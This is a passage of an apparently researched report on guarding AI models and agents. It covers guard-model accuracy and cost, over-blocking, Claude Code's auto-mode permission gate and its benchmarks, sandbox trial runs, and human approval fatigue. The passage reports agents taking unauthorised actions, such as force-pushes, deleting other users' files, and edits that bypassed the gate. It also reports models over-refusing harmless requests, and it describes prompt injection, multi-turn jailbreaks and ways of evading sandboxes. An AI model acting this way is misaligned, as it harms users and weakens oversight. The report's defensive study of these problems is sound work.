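| PolyGuard-Qwen | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 s | $0.243 |

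Checking 100,000 replies would cost $1.40 with Ministral and $95 with GPT-5.2. But Ministral would raise nearly 6,900 false alarms, and paying people to read those would cost far more than the $93.60 saved. The price of a specialised guard depends mostly on how the developer runs it. Processing replies in batches cuts the cost of Qwen3Guard to about one cent per 1,000. Batching suits a nightly review of logs better than a live chat, where users are waiting for answers.

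The false-positive rates would probably be higher in real use. The researchers measured them on 300 exchanges chosen to be clearly harmless, and the benchmark leaves out borderline content, long conversations and real traffic.

### Unfamiliar requests, other languages and long conversations

A guard can score well on public test sets because it has learned what those sets look like. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Qwen3Guard 8B scored 91.0% on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 33.8% on 145 new ones. It may have trained on some of the public prompts, and part of the drop occurred because the new prompts were subtler. The public score was still a poor guide to how the guard would handle new requests. Against determined attackers, detection falls further below published rates.

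Guards, like toxicity classifiers, can be much less accurate outside English. On a set of harmful prompts in many languages, the Qwen team measured an F1 of 93.9% in English and 17.3% in Arabic for WildGuard, an older guard. Qwen3Guard 8B in strict mode had a much smaller gap, with 92.1% in English and 88.4% in Arabic. Newer multilingual guards can still be less accurate in some languages. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports a miss rate for harmful replies of 4.6% in English and 22.2% in Hindi, a difference that an average over all 17 languages in the test would hide.

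Long conversations are difficult to guard because a user can ask several innocent-looking questions whose answers become harmful when combined. A guard that checks one message at a time can miss this. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) built a detector that summarises each message as a set of numbers, then looks for patterns across the whole dialogue. On 14,038 conversations, it reached an F1 of 94%, compared with 87% for Claude Opus 4.7, with half the false-positive rate. The researchers work for Zscaler, a security company, so an independent test would be useful.

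A guard model can also miss a harmful passage in a long text that it would catch if the passage appeared alone. *AprielGuard* (2025) tested for this by inserting harmful content at different depths in long reports and conversations. Any team can run the same test with its own documents.

### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

Guards can also *over-block*, which means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (2023) measures this problem in chat models with safe questions that contain alarming words. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused to answer how to blow up a balloon, calling the question "not meaningful". The researchers attributed such refusals to models overreacting to particular words.

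Researchers now use XSTest to test guards as well, but Ovalle and colleagues found that many models score above 95% on several public sets, so these sets no longer distinguish good guards from the best ones. A company can write a harder list of harmless requests that sound dangerous, drawn from its own trade. For example, customers ask a software firm how to kill a process or a garden centre how to poison slugs. The developer should report the false-positive rate on this list separately, since it will be higher than on ordinary messages.

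Detectors built to catch attacks on a model's safeguards are the most likely to flag harmless requests written in the style of such attacks. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, the typical specialised detector flagged 50.4% of these requests, and the typical general model 14.2%. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the harmful requests but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones. The researchers count every flag on a harmless request as an error. A bank might reasonably disagree, since few of its customers have an honest reason to write that way, but a site for fiction writers would lose many legitimate users if it blocked these requests.

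Documents cause a different kind of false alarm. Singh and colleagues found that Nvidia's guard rarely flagged harmless diagrams or exam questions but more often flagged harmless scanned forms and letters, which can appear to contain private information. An AI assistant for accountants handles such documents all day, so a guard with an excellent average score could still be a poor choice for it.

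### How Anthropic reduced false alarms

Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers* are guards that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that a language model generates training examples from a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content. The classifiers also train on a large pool of harmless text to learn what to allow. The first version checked requests and replies separately. It refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which Anthropic considered too much for general use.

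*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic improved on this. One classifier now judges each reply together with the request, because some replies look harmless on their own. Anthropic also split the work into two stages, with a first check that takes little compute and screens everything, and a slower classifier that examines only what the first one flags. Many false alarms are tolerable at the first stage because a flag there leads to a second look instead of a refusal.

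In the final design, the first stage is a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the protected model already computes while writing its reply. The probe uses almost no extra compute and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with the classifier's.

| Design | Real traffic refused | Computing cost compared with the older design |
|---|---|---|
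| Separate checks on requests and replies | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Anthropic measured the figures in the last row on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the classifiers running in the background. The refusal rate fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but a later version of the older design had already reached 0.073%, so the two stages account for little of the drop. They mainly made a more careful check practical. The refusal rate also depends partly on the classifiers' thresholds, which Anthropic tuned to refuse about 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations.

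At a refusal rate of 0.05%, the support chat would have 50 refusals a week, including correct ones. A general-purpose guard is unlikely to match that rate. Anthropic's classifiers cover one narrow subject that few people ask about, whereas a guard for harassment, fraud and self-harm has to distinguish harmful from acceptable messages in everyday conversation.

Developers who use another company's model usually can't attach a probe to it, but they can use two guards in sequence. Suppose the support chat's first guard flags 95% of harmful messages and 5% of harmless ones, which sends 5,090 messages to a second guard. If the second guard flags 95% of the harmful messages it receives and 2% of the harmless ones, this leaves about 90 correct alarms and 100 false ones. Recall is the same as with the single guard, but nearly half of the alarms are correct, up from 4%.

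That calculation assumes that the second guard is no more likely to make a mistake on the flagged messages than on any others. In practice, if one guard wrongly flags a harmless message, another is more likely to do the same, especially if both were trained on similar data. The developer therefore has to measure the second guard on messages that the first one has flagged, because its false-positive rate on ordinary traffic will underestimate its rate on those messages.

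## Checking each action before it runs

Checking an action is harder than detecting abuse or a dangerous request, which guard models can often do from the words alone. An action gate must determine what a command will do and what the user has allowed.

Existing gates get this information in different ways. Claude Code's auto mode reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. TS-Guard, a guard model, also reads what the tools returned. Caper, a newer system, first runs each command in a sandbox and checks what it changed.

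### How auto mode decides

Newer versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). When the agent proposes a tool call, Claude Code goes through these steps:

1. It applies any permission rules that the user or company has written. A "deny" rule blocks the call, and an "ask" rule makes the agent wait for the user.
2. It allows tools that can't change anything, such as reading files and searching code. It also allows specific commands that the user has approved in advance, but it ignores approvals so broad that they would let the agent run any program.
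3. It allows edits to files inside the project, because the programmer can review them later in version control.
4. It sends everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project, to a classifier, a language model that stands in for a human approver. The classifier gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt.
5. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.

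When a call is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user.

The classifier follows more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data, weakening security settings or sending private material outside the organisation. It also decides whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic instructs it to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

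### Why the classifier never reads the agent's explanations

Anthropic hides the agent's own explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't lead it to a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user approved the action earlier. It also hides tool results, because instructions planted by outsiders usually arrive in them.

Suppose a user says "cancel my job", and the agent looks up the running jobs and picks one. The classifier's input includes the job's number in the cancel command, but the list it came from has been removed, so the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it invented.

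Anthropic tried giving the classifier different inputs. When it also read the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on overeager actions. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. By August 2026, Anthropic had started giving the classifier a few extra facts, such as whether code is about to go to a public or private repository and whether a command could discard unsaved work.

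### What 52 cases can show

Anthropic published these first results in March 2026:

| | Wrongly blocked, of 10,000 real tool calls | Missed, of 52 real overeager actions | Missed, of 1,000 invented data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also lets through some harmful actions that the quick answer would have stopped. Without the step, Claude Code would stop those actions, but it would also wrongly interrupt the agent about once in every twelve calls.

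The 17% is a rough figure because it comes from about nine misses. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For a share *p* of *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 9/52 and *n* = 52, this gives 19.6% ± 10.2%, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. That range accounts only for sampling error. All 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed.

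In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions to fix the problem but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Although auto mode later outperformed human testers in one of Anthropic's studies, the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

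### The same gate on ambiguous requests

If consent is the weak point, vague requests should be the hardest test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete stored files or branches. The researchers ran it on auto mode in April 2026. Some requests name the exact item, while others are as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". For each request, the researchers decided in advance which items the agent was allowed to change, and they placed similar items belonging to other people or environments next to them.

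The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | 27 | 115 | 142 |
| Authorised actions | 22 | 89 | 111 |

Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions, or 81%, and wrongly blocked about 20% of the authorised ones.

Part of the reason is that edits inside the project skip the classifier. The test projects listed their jobs and stored files in ordinary project files. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited a list instead, using the tool it had rather than trying to evade the gate. It made 93 such edits, 51 of them unauthorised, and all 93 went through.

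Reviewing edits after they are made works for unreleased source code, but it works less well when a project's files control running systems, because an edit may take effect before anyone looks at it.

Checking those edits would not have solved the problem, though. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions that did reach it (70%) and wrongly blocked 22 of the 69 authorised ones (32%). It blocked actions much more often on live systems than on test systems, but it wasn't much better at telling authorised actions from unauthorised ones. The false-positive rate rose from 9% on test systems to 35% on live systems, while the miss rate fell only from 88% to 75%.

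A language model assigned the labels, and a person who checked 50 of them agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would only lower the overall miss rate to 79.6%, so labelling errors don't explain the result.

### How 17% and 81% can both be right

A gate's miss rate depends on which harmful actions it is tested on. Anthropic's 52 actions had already seemed wrong to someone, while AmPermBench consists of cases chosen to be borderline.

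Suppose that 90 of every 100 overeager actions in ordinary use are clear and 10 are ambiguous, and that auto mode misses 10% of the clear ones and 80% of the ambiguous ones. It then misses 9 + 8 = 17 of the 100. On a test made up only of ambiguous actions, it would miss 80%. These shares are invented, but they show that the two results could differ this much even if both were measured well. Ji and colleagues make the same point about their own figure.

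A team therefore can't adopt either number as its own miss rate. It should expect a rate closer to Anthropic's figure if its users give precise instructions and changes to its project files don't affect live systems. AmPermBench's figure is a better estimate if users give vague instructions, such as "tidy up the old jobs", on a shared cluster.

### Telling the gate what the user allows

The benchmark's labels can also depend on rules the gate was never given. For example, a request to delete old files for a range of tickets may not specify whose files, but the labels permit deleting only the user's own. A gate that allows other users' files to be deleted is then marked wrong.

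In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues reran AmPermBench on newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, each with its own automatic gate (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). Claude Code's gate missed 54% of the unauthorised actions, Codex's missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned.

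The researchers then added one sentence to each request describing which items the agent could change, for example only files in the test environment that belonged to Alex and to one project. They submitted the same recorded actions to the gates again, without running them:

| Gate | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, limits stated |
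|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which moving a threshold can't achieve. When the agents repeated the full tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs.

This is the easiest improvement in the section to make, but the researchers tested it only with ideal input. They took the sentences from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, whereas a real user's sentences would sometimes be incomplete or wrong. The result for Claude Code also rests on only 24 unauthorised actions, and its gate was inconsistent, missing 13 of them in the original run, then 10 and 16 when the researchers submitted the same actions again.

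Switching to a stronger model did not make up for a lack of clear limits. Misses stayed about the same for Qwen Code and rose slightly for Codex. For Claude Code, they fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the replacement, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to judge any of the 197 cases that reached the reasoning step, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. The miss rate does not reflect false blocks, which rose from 23 to 134 in a separate set of 224 authorised actions.

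Leaving out tool results made a difference once the limits were clear. A command to cancel a job contains only the job's number, while its owner appears in the results of an earlier search. Across the models that Yang and colleagues tested under a common procedure, 60% of unauthorised cancellations went undetected when the limits were stated without the tool results, and 4% when the tool results were added. A gate that leaves out tool results to protect against injected instructions, as auto mode does, needs to get such facts another way, for instance by having ordinary code look up the owner.

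Codex's reviewer rates how well the user authorised each action and how risky the action is. It approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised but of medium risk, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. A developer who wants the user's limits to be binding has to write the gate's decision rule so that a low risk rating can't override them.

### A commissioned test of prompt injection

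All of AmPermBench's requests are innocent. Anthropic commissioned a test of prompt injection from the company Trajectory Labs and published the results in August 2026. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios in which planted instructions could lead to leaked data, fraud or stolen passwords, and did not share them with Anthropic. It tried each scenario ten times on each model, for 720 attempts per model.

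| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without the gate | Attacks that succeeded with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The result is good news for users of Claude Code, but it is weak evidence of how well auto mode itself works. An average success rate of 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the models had resisted almost every attempt before the gate could act. The evidence that a gate can reduce injection comes from OpenAI's product, where successful injections fell by more than two-thirds.

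The 720 attempts are also weaker evidence than 720 independent trials would be, because the ten attempts at each scenario probably tend to end the same way. No successes in 720 independent trials would put the true rate below about 0.4%, but with only 72 independent trials, the rate could still be about 4%.

Anthropic paid for the test, and its products performed best. The attackers had refined their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to the models or gates under test, though a determined attacker would. The test also left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension, and OpenAI released a new version of its gate shortly before Anthropic published. Willison finds auto mode better than constant approval prompts but wants more independent confirmation of the injection result. In a separate exercise by Apollo Research, the classifier still missed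 7% of synthetic attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it.

### Judging each step with the history in view

Some injected actions look like part of the user's task. A payment to an unfamiliar account may be what the user asked for, or it may come from a sentence in a forged invoice. To distinguish these cases, a gate may need the tool results that auto mode withholds.

In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a model called TS-Guard to check an agent's tool calls before they run. TS-Guard reads the user's request, the agent's earlier steps and their results, and the proposed call. It writes a short analysis, then answers whether the request is harmful, whether the call is connected to an attack, and whether the call is safe. During training, it earned a third of the reward for each correct answer.

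The researchers compared TS-Guard with other models on recorded steps from several agent benchmarks. One of these, AgentDojo, is a set of office and banking tasks with injected instructions, and supplied 1,220 calls, 352 of them unsafe. The published accuracy and recall imply these error rates:

| Model | Unsafe calls missed | Safe calls wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 62% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78% | 4% |
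| Qwen3Guard 8B | 98% | 1% |
| TS-Guard | 11% | 7% |

Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard look for harmful content, so they missed unsafe actions that contain none, such as a transfer of money. GPT-4o instead raised false alarms. Once an injected instruction appeared in the history, it flagged most later calls, even those where the agent had ignored the instruction and carried on with its work.

What happens after a guard flags an action also affects how many tasks the agent completes. Without a guard, attacks on an agent built on GPT-4o succeeded 56% of the time, and the agent completed 27% of its users' tasks. When the session ended as soon as TS-Guard flagged an action, attacks succeeded only 1% of the time, but completed tasks also fell, to 21%. When the agent instead received TS-Guard's analysis and could try again, the attack success rate stayed at 1% and completed tasks rose to 43%. The analysis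 also helped protect a different agent on another benchmark, where 7% of attacks succeeded when the agent received all of it, compared with 26% when it received only the safety rating.

These agents used models that are old by late 2026, and a specialised guard can fail on kinds of cases it wasn't trained on. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026), a vendor's study of its own product, gives less encouraging results for checking tool calls. Agents took unsafe actions in 10.6% of runs with no guard, 8.1% when the guard read only their text, and 7.7% when it judged the tool call. The difference between checking the text and checking the call could easily be due to chance.

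### The same command with different effects

All the gates so far check only text, which sometimes doesn't show what an action will do. For example, programmers often type `make clean` to remove files that a computer can regenerate. The command follows instructions in a project file called a Makefile, which somebody else may have written. It can delete a folder of temporary files in one project and the source code with its entire history in another.

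Auto mode's classifier examines scripts that the agent writes during the session, because their contents appear in the agent's tool calls. The contents of a script that was already in the project don't appear there, and if the agent opens the script before running it, the classifier never receives the output.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, designed Caper to judge a command by what it does. For each shell command, it works like this:

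1. It takes a snapshot of the agent's sandbox, which has no network connection.
2. It runs the command there, records which files the command reads and changes and which connections it attempts, and holds back the output.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of the consequences. The report shows what changed in small text files, and notes any access to passwords without copying them.
4. A language model compares the report with the user's request and decides.
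5. If the model allows the command, the sandbox keeps the changes and the agent receives the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

In one recorded case, an agent ran a project script that was supposed to check for missing packages. The report showed that the script had read a file of passwords and tried to connect to three network addresses, 16 times each, and Caper blocked it. Nothing in the request or the command would have revealed this.

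The condensing step is necessary because a typical command produced 62.5 kilobytes of raw records, most of them irrelevant. The typical report was under one kilobyte.

### Results on SABER and on hidden harm

The researchers tested Caper on two benchmarks. SABER, by Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), places an agent in a realistic software project and evaluates its actions. The danger may come from instructions planted in the project's files, a reckless method the agent chooses for a reasonable task, or an ordinary request that is unsafe given a warning in the project, such as a sign that a database is live. The best of 13 models in the original study completed only 31% of the 716 tasks safely. The Caper tests used the 682 tasks that need only shell commands.

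They built the other benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, themselves. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does its job but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each task has a harmless version with the same request, command and files, but the tool does only its job, so a gate should not block it.

All the rows below use the same agent model, GLM-5.3-Flash:

| Gate | SABER: harm done | SABER: completed safely | Hidden harm: harm done | Hidden harm: completed safely | Harmless twins blocked |
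|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own harness | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

Caper inside Claude Code is the fairest comparison with auto mode because only the gate differs. The difference in results is very large on hidden harm but smaller on SABER, at 10.0% against 14.8%, where the 95% intervals overlap slightly. Auto mode ran with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as its classifier instead of Anthropic's own model, so its results reflect the design more than the product customers use.

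The hidden tasks suit Caper unusually well because the harm is always a change to a local file, which Caper's report shows. SABER's harms are more varied, and Caper's lead depended on the type of harm. In the researchers' own harness, Caper reduced information leaks to 4.3% of tasks, compared with 18.5% for auto mode. On tasks that threatened stored data, auto mode did about as well as Caper (13.0% against 14.3%).

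Caper also left more tasks unfinished. On SABER, it cut harm by 13 percentage points compared with no gate, but the share of tasks that the agent either completed safely or sensibly declined rose by only about one point. Most of the tasks it kept from causing harm apparently went unfinished. An unfinished task is usually better than a harmful one, but teams should expect more unfinished work.

Blocking a command can still lead to a better result. When a user asked for a database update, auto mode allowed a command that also deleted three tables. Caper blocked the same command after its report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The agent then read the script, made a backup and ran only the part that did the update.

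### Why reading more text raised false blocks

Wu and colleagues also gave Caper's approver different amounts of information and tested it on the hidden-harm tasks:

| What the approver reads | Harm done | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The whole conversation and a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The whole conversation and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
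| The command and the observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

When the approver saw the whole conversation, it prevented much more harm but also blocked more of the safe twins. A dangerous task and its twin have the same request and command, so the extra text is the same for both unless the agent happened to read the tool's code. Without that code, the extra text can make the approver more suspicious of running an unknown tool, but the approver can't tell from it which of the two tools is safe.

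Predicting a command's effects has a similar weakness. The same model that acted as the approver first read the command and any files it referred to, then described what would probably happen. This prevented even more harm, but the approver remained unsure and blocked just as many twins, including every twin whose tool was a compiled program the model couldn't read. Only the observed effects distinguished the two actions in each pair.

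As the last row suggests, a gate can work without the user's request in this benchmark because destroying the file is always wrong, but it needs the request in other settings. If a user asks the agent to delete the source folder, the report will show that the folder was deleted, and only the request makes that acceptable.

The results also show that a text-based guard can transfer badly. On the hidden-harm tasks, TS-Guard blocked 39% of all commands but caught the harmful one in only 9% of tasks, and it blocked the same share of twins. The harm rate was 94%, compared with 72% without any gate, perhaps because the agent could no longer inspect a tool before running it.

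Who judges a command's effects also matters. YoloFS, which the benchmark builds on, shows the agent a summary of each command's changes and lets the agent undo them. It reduced hidden harm only to 35%. Of the 36 runs in which the agent undid nothing, 33 ended in harm. Caper instead has a separate model decide whether to keep the changes before they become permanent.

### Effects that leave the sandbox

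Restoring a snapshot brings back local files, but it can't recall an email, reverse a payment or recover a deleted database on another company's server. Caper therefore disconnects the network during the trial to prevent such effects. The approver then learns that the command tried to contact a server, but not what the server would have done.

A trial run of the command to delete shared branches would show little more than an attempted connection to the server. At PocketOS, a trial run would have shown a request to Railway, but not that the storage held live customer data. In both cases, Caper's report would give the gate little information beyond the command itself. Some services offer a test copy or a "dry run" that lists what an action would affect, and a developer can give that result to the gate.

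Many legitimate commands need the network too. The researchers suggest letting commands reach package registries, since whatever they download stays in the sandbox. They suggest sending other traffic to a program that records each request and returns a placeholder.

Caper checks only shell commands, so it would not examine the file edits that got past auto mode in AmPermBench. A program can also evade Caper by running harmlessly during the trial and causing harm later, or by detecting that it is in a sandbox. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to Caper in these ways.

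The delay is modest. The approver typically takes about three seconds, with or without the report, and the sandbox adds 0.5 seconds for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one. On SABER, each task cost about 2 cents with Caper and 0.6 cents without a gate.

### Choosing a check for each action

The right gate depends on where the deciding fact is:

| Proposed action | What decides whether it is acceptable | Suitable check |
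|---|---|---|
| Publish a package that only staff may release | The command itself | A rule that always blocks it |
| Delete old branches on a shared server | Which branches the user meant | A text-based gate, with the limits written down |
| Run a build script from the project | What the script changes here | A trial run in a sandbox |
| Pay a supplier's invoice | Whether the invoice is genuine | A rule limiting the payee and the amount, then a person |

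Rules should come first because they are fast, free and predictable. In Claude Code, "deny" rules apply even in the mode that skips all approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. But a rule is useful only if the command alone is enough to decide whether to allow it.

An agent that is blocked from doing anything irreversible can't complete much of what customers ask for. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate close to this, which refused any action that couldn't be reversed well enough, according to a hand-written list of how to reverse each tool's effects. In simulated customer service, the gate improved the average score in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and business. It helped weaker models with airline bookings and often made stronger models worse. It is better to send irreversible actions to a stricter check than to forbid them.

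A text-based gate works well for actions whose meaning is clear from the call, such as sending a message or changing a named record. Before paying for a stronger model, a developer should write down whose records, which environment and which projects the agent may act on, and give both the agent and the gate that description. The agent should ask if the limits are unclear.

Trial runs are worth the extra engineering when an agent runs code that neither it nor the user wrote, as it does in most work on existing software projects. A developer can combine the two kinds of gate by giving the text-based one a report of the trial run's effects.

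A team should test any gate by pairing each harmful action with a similar-looking harmless one, such as the same delete command run on a colleague's branch and on the user's own. If the gate blocks both or allows both, it lacks the information to tell them apart, and a stricter setting will only replace missed harmful actions with blocked harmless ones. The test should also include file edits and any other route that bypasses the gate.

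## Asking a person to approve

An action gate can check that an invoice comes from a known supplier and falls under a limit. But if the manager cancelled the order by phone that morning, the gate can't detect it unless someone recorded the cancellation where a program could find it. The main reason to ask a person before the money goes out is to use knowledge like the manager's.

Asking for approval helps only if the person reads the request. Anthropic uses the term *approval fatigue* for when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Hospitals have a similar problem with monitors that beep all day, and browsers had it long before agents did. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) cites a 2013 study in which people clicked through 70.2% of one type of security warning in Chrome. Research on automation also describes *automation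 bias*, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes instead of checking it.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic compared it with human approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

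The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Gate blocked | Gate allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the gate stopped 89%. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the gate alone. A person who has been clicking through routine prompts therefore adds little protection beyond the gate. Someone who received only a few unusual requests might do better, but the study didn't test that.

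Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the gate's refusal rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't explain why about five in six testers approved a dangerous command near the start of a session.

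People who approve a dangerous command may not have been looking for one. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. About a third of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two-thirds of them. Players knew the game was about spotting threats, and some succeeded partly by blocking nearly everything. Still, many people can evidently recognise a dangerous command when they expect one.

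Anthropic was studying its own product, which it wanted customers to leave running for hours. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often either side would have refused harmless ones.

The choice of command matters most, though. Anthropic's study tested people on clearly dangerous commands, the part of the job that suits a program best, because recognising them takes no knowledge of what the user wants. On vague requests, the user may be the only one who knows the right answer. Auto mode missed 81% of unauthorised actions on such requests in an earlier benchmark, but the study does not show whether people would do better.

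### Approvals in real use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic contrasts it with how users treat the plans that Claude presents before starting work, where they reject 39%. Users evidently read the plans, but they may reject one because they can think of a better one, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of caution.

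Users' settings are better evidence that users tire of permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

The company also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. The share in auto mode was 2.4%, and it was lower than with manual approval at every level of severity.

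These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so a lower share doesn't necessarily mean less harm. Suppose people ran the same number of sessions in each mode, and ten in each did serious harm. If the safety system flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the harm was equal. Anthropic published the shares without the counts used to calculate them.

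People also choose their own mode, so users of different modes may differ in other ways. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* summarises earlier Anthropic data in which new users let Claude Code run without any approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. If auto mode also attracts experienced users, the lower rate of harm may partly reflect their clearer instructions. The comparison could also understate the gate's benefit if those users take on riskier work.

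### Responses to Anthropic's conclusion

Willison, who prefers auto mode to constant prompts, points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) blame much of the poor oversight on how agents are designed. They argue that developers tell users to review and double-check without giving them the means to do so, and that long use of AI weakens the skills needed for checking. If they are right, it is worth trying better approval prompts before concluding that people can't oversee agents. Removing most prompts could also leave people out of practice for the few decisions they still make.

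Anthropic advises reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems by hand. This advice fits the company's findings only if reviewers get few requests and have enough time to examine each one, rather than clicking through prompts.

### How closely people look

Surveys suggest that the problem isn't confined to Claude Code. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read them carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Practitioners are probably less careful than these answers suggest. In a small set of interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people could describe their attention slipping but often hadn't noticed it at the time.

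Developers who review their agents' code carefully may still approve the agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident, or of a worrying practice, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The survey can't show why, but it gives little reason to expect that training on past incidents would help much.

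Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' contributions to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments fell by 22% as reviewers gained experience. Approval of human-written code fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues couldn't rule out that the agents' code had improved, which might have justified the reviewers' more relaxed approach.

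### Which actions to ask about

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a reviewer who gets tired. In the model, safety is highest when the system sends the reviewer only some of the risky actions. In practice, it is hard to choose which ones to leave out.

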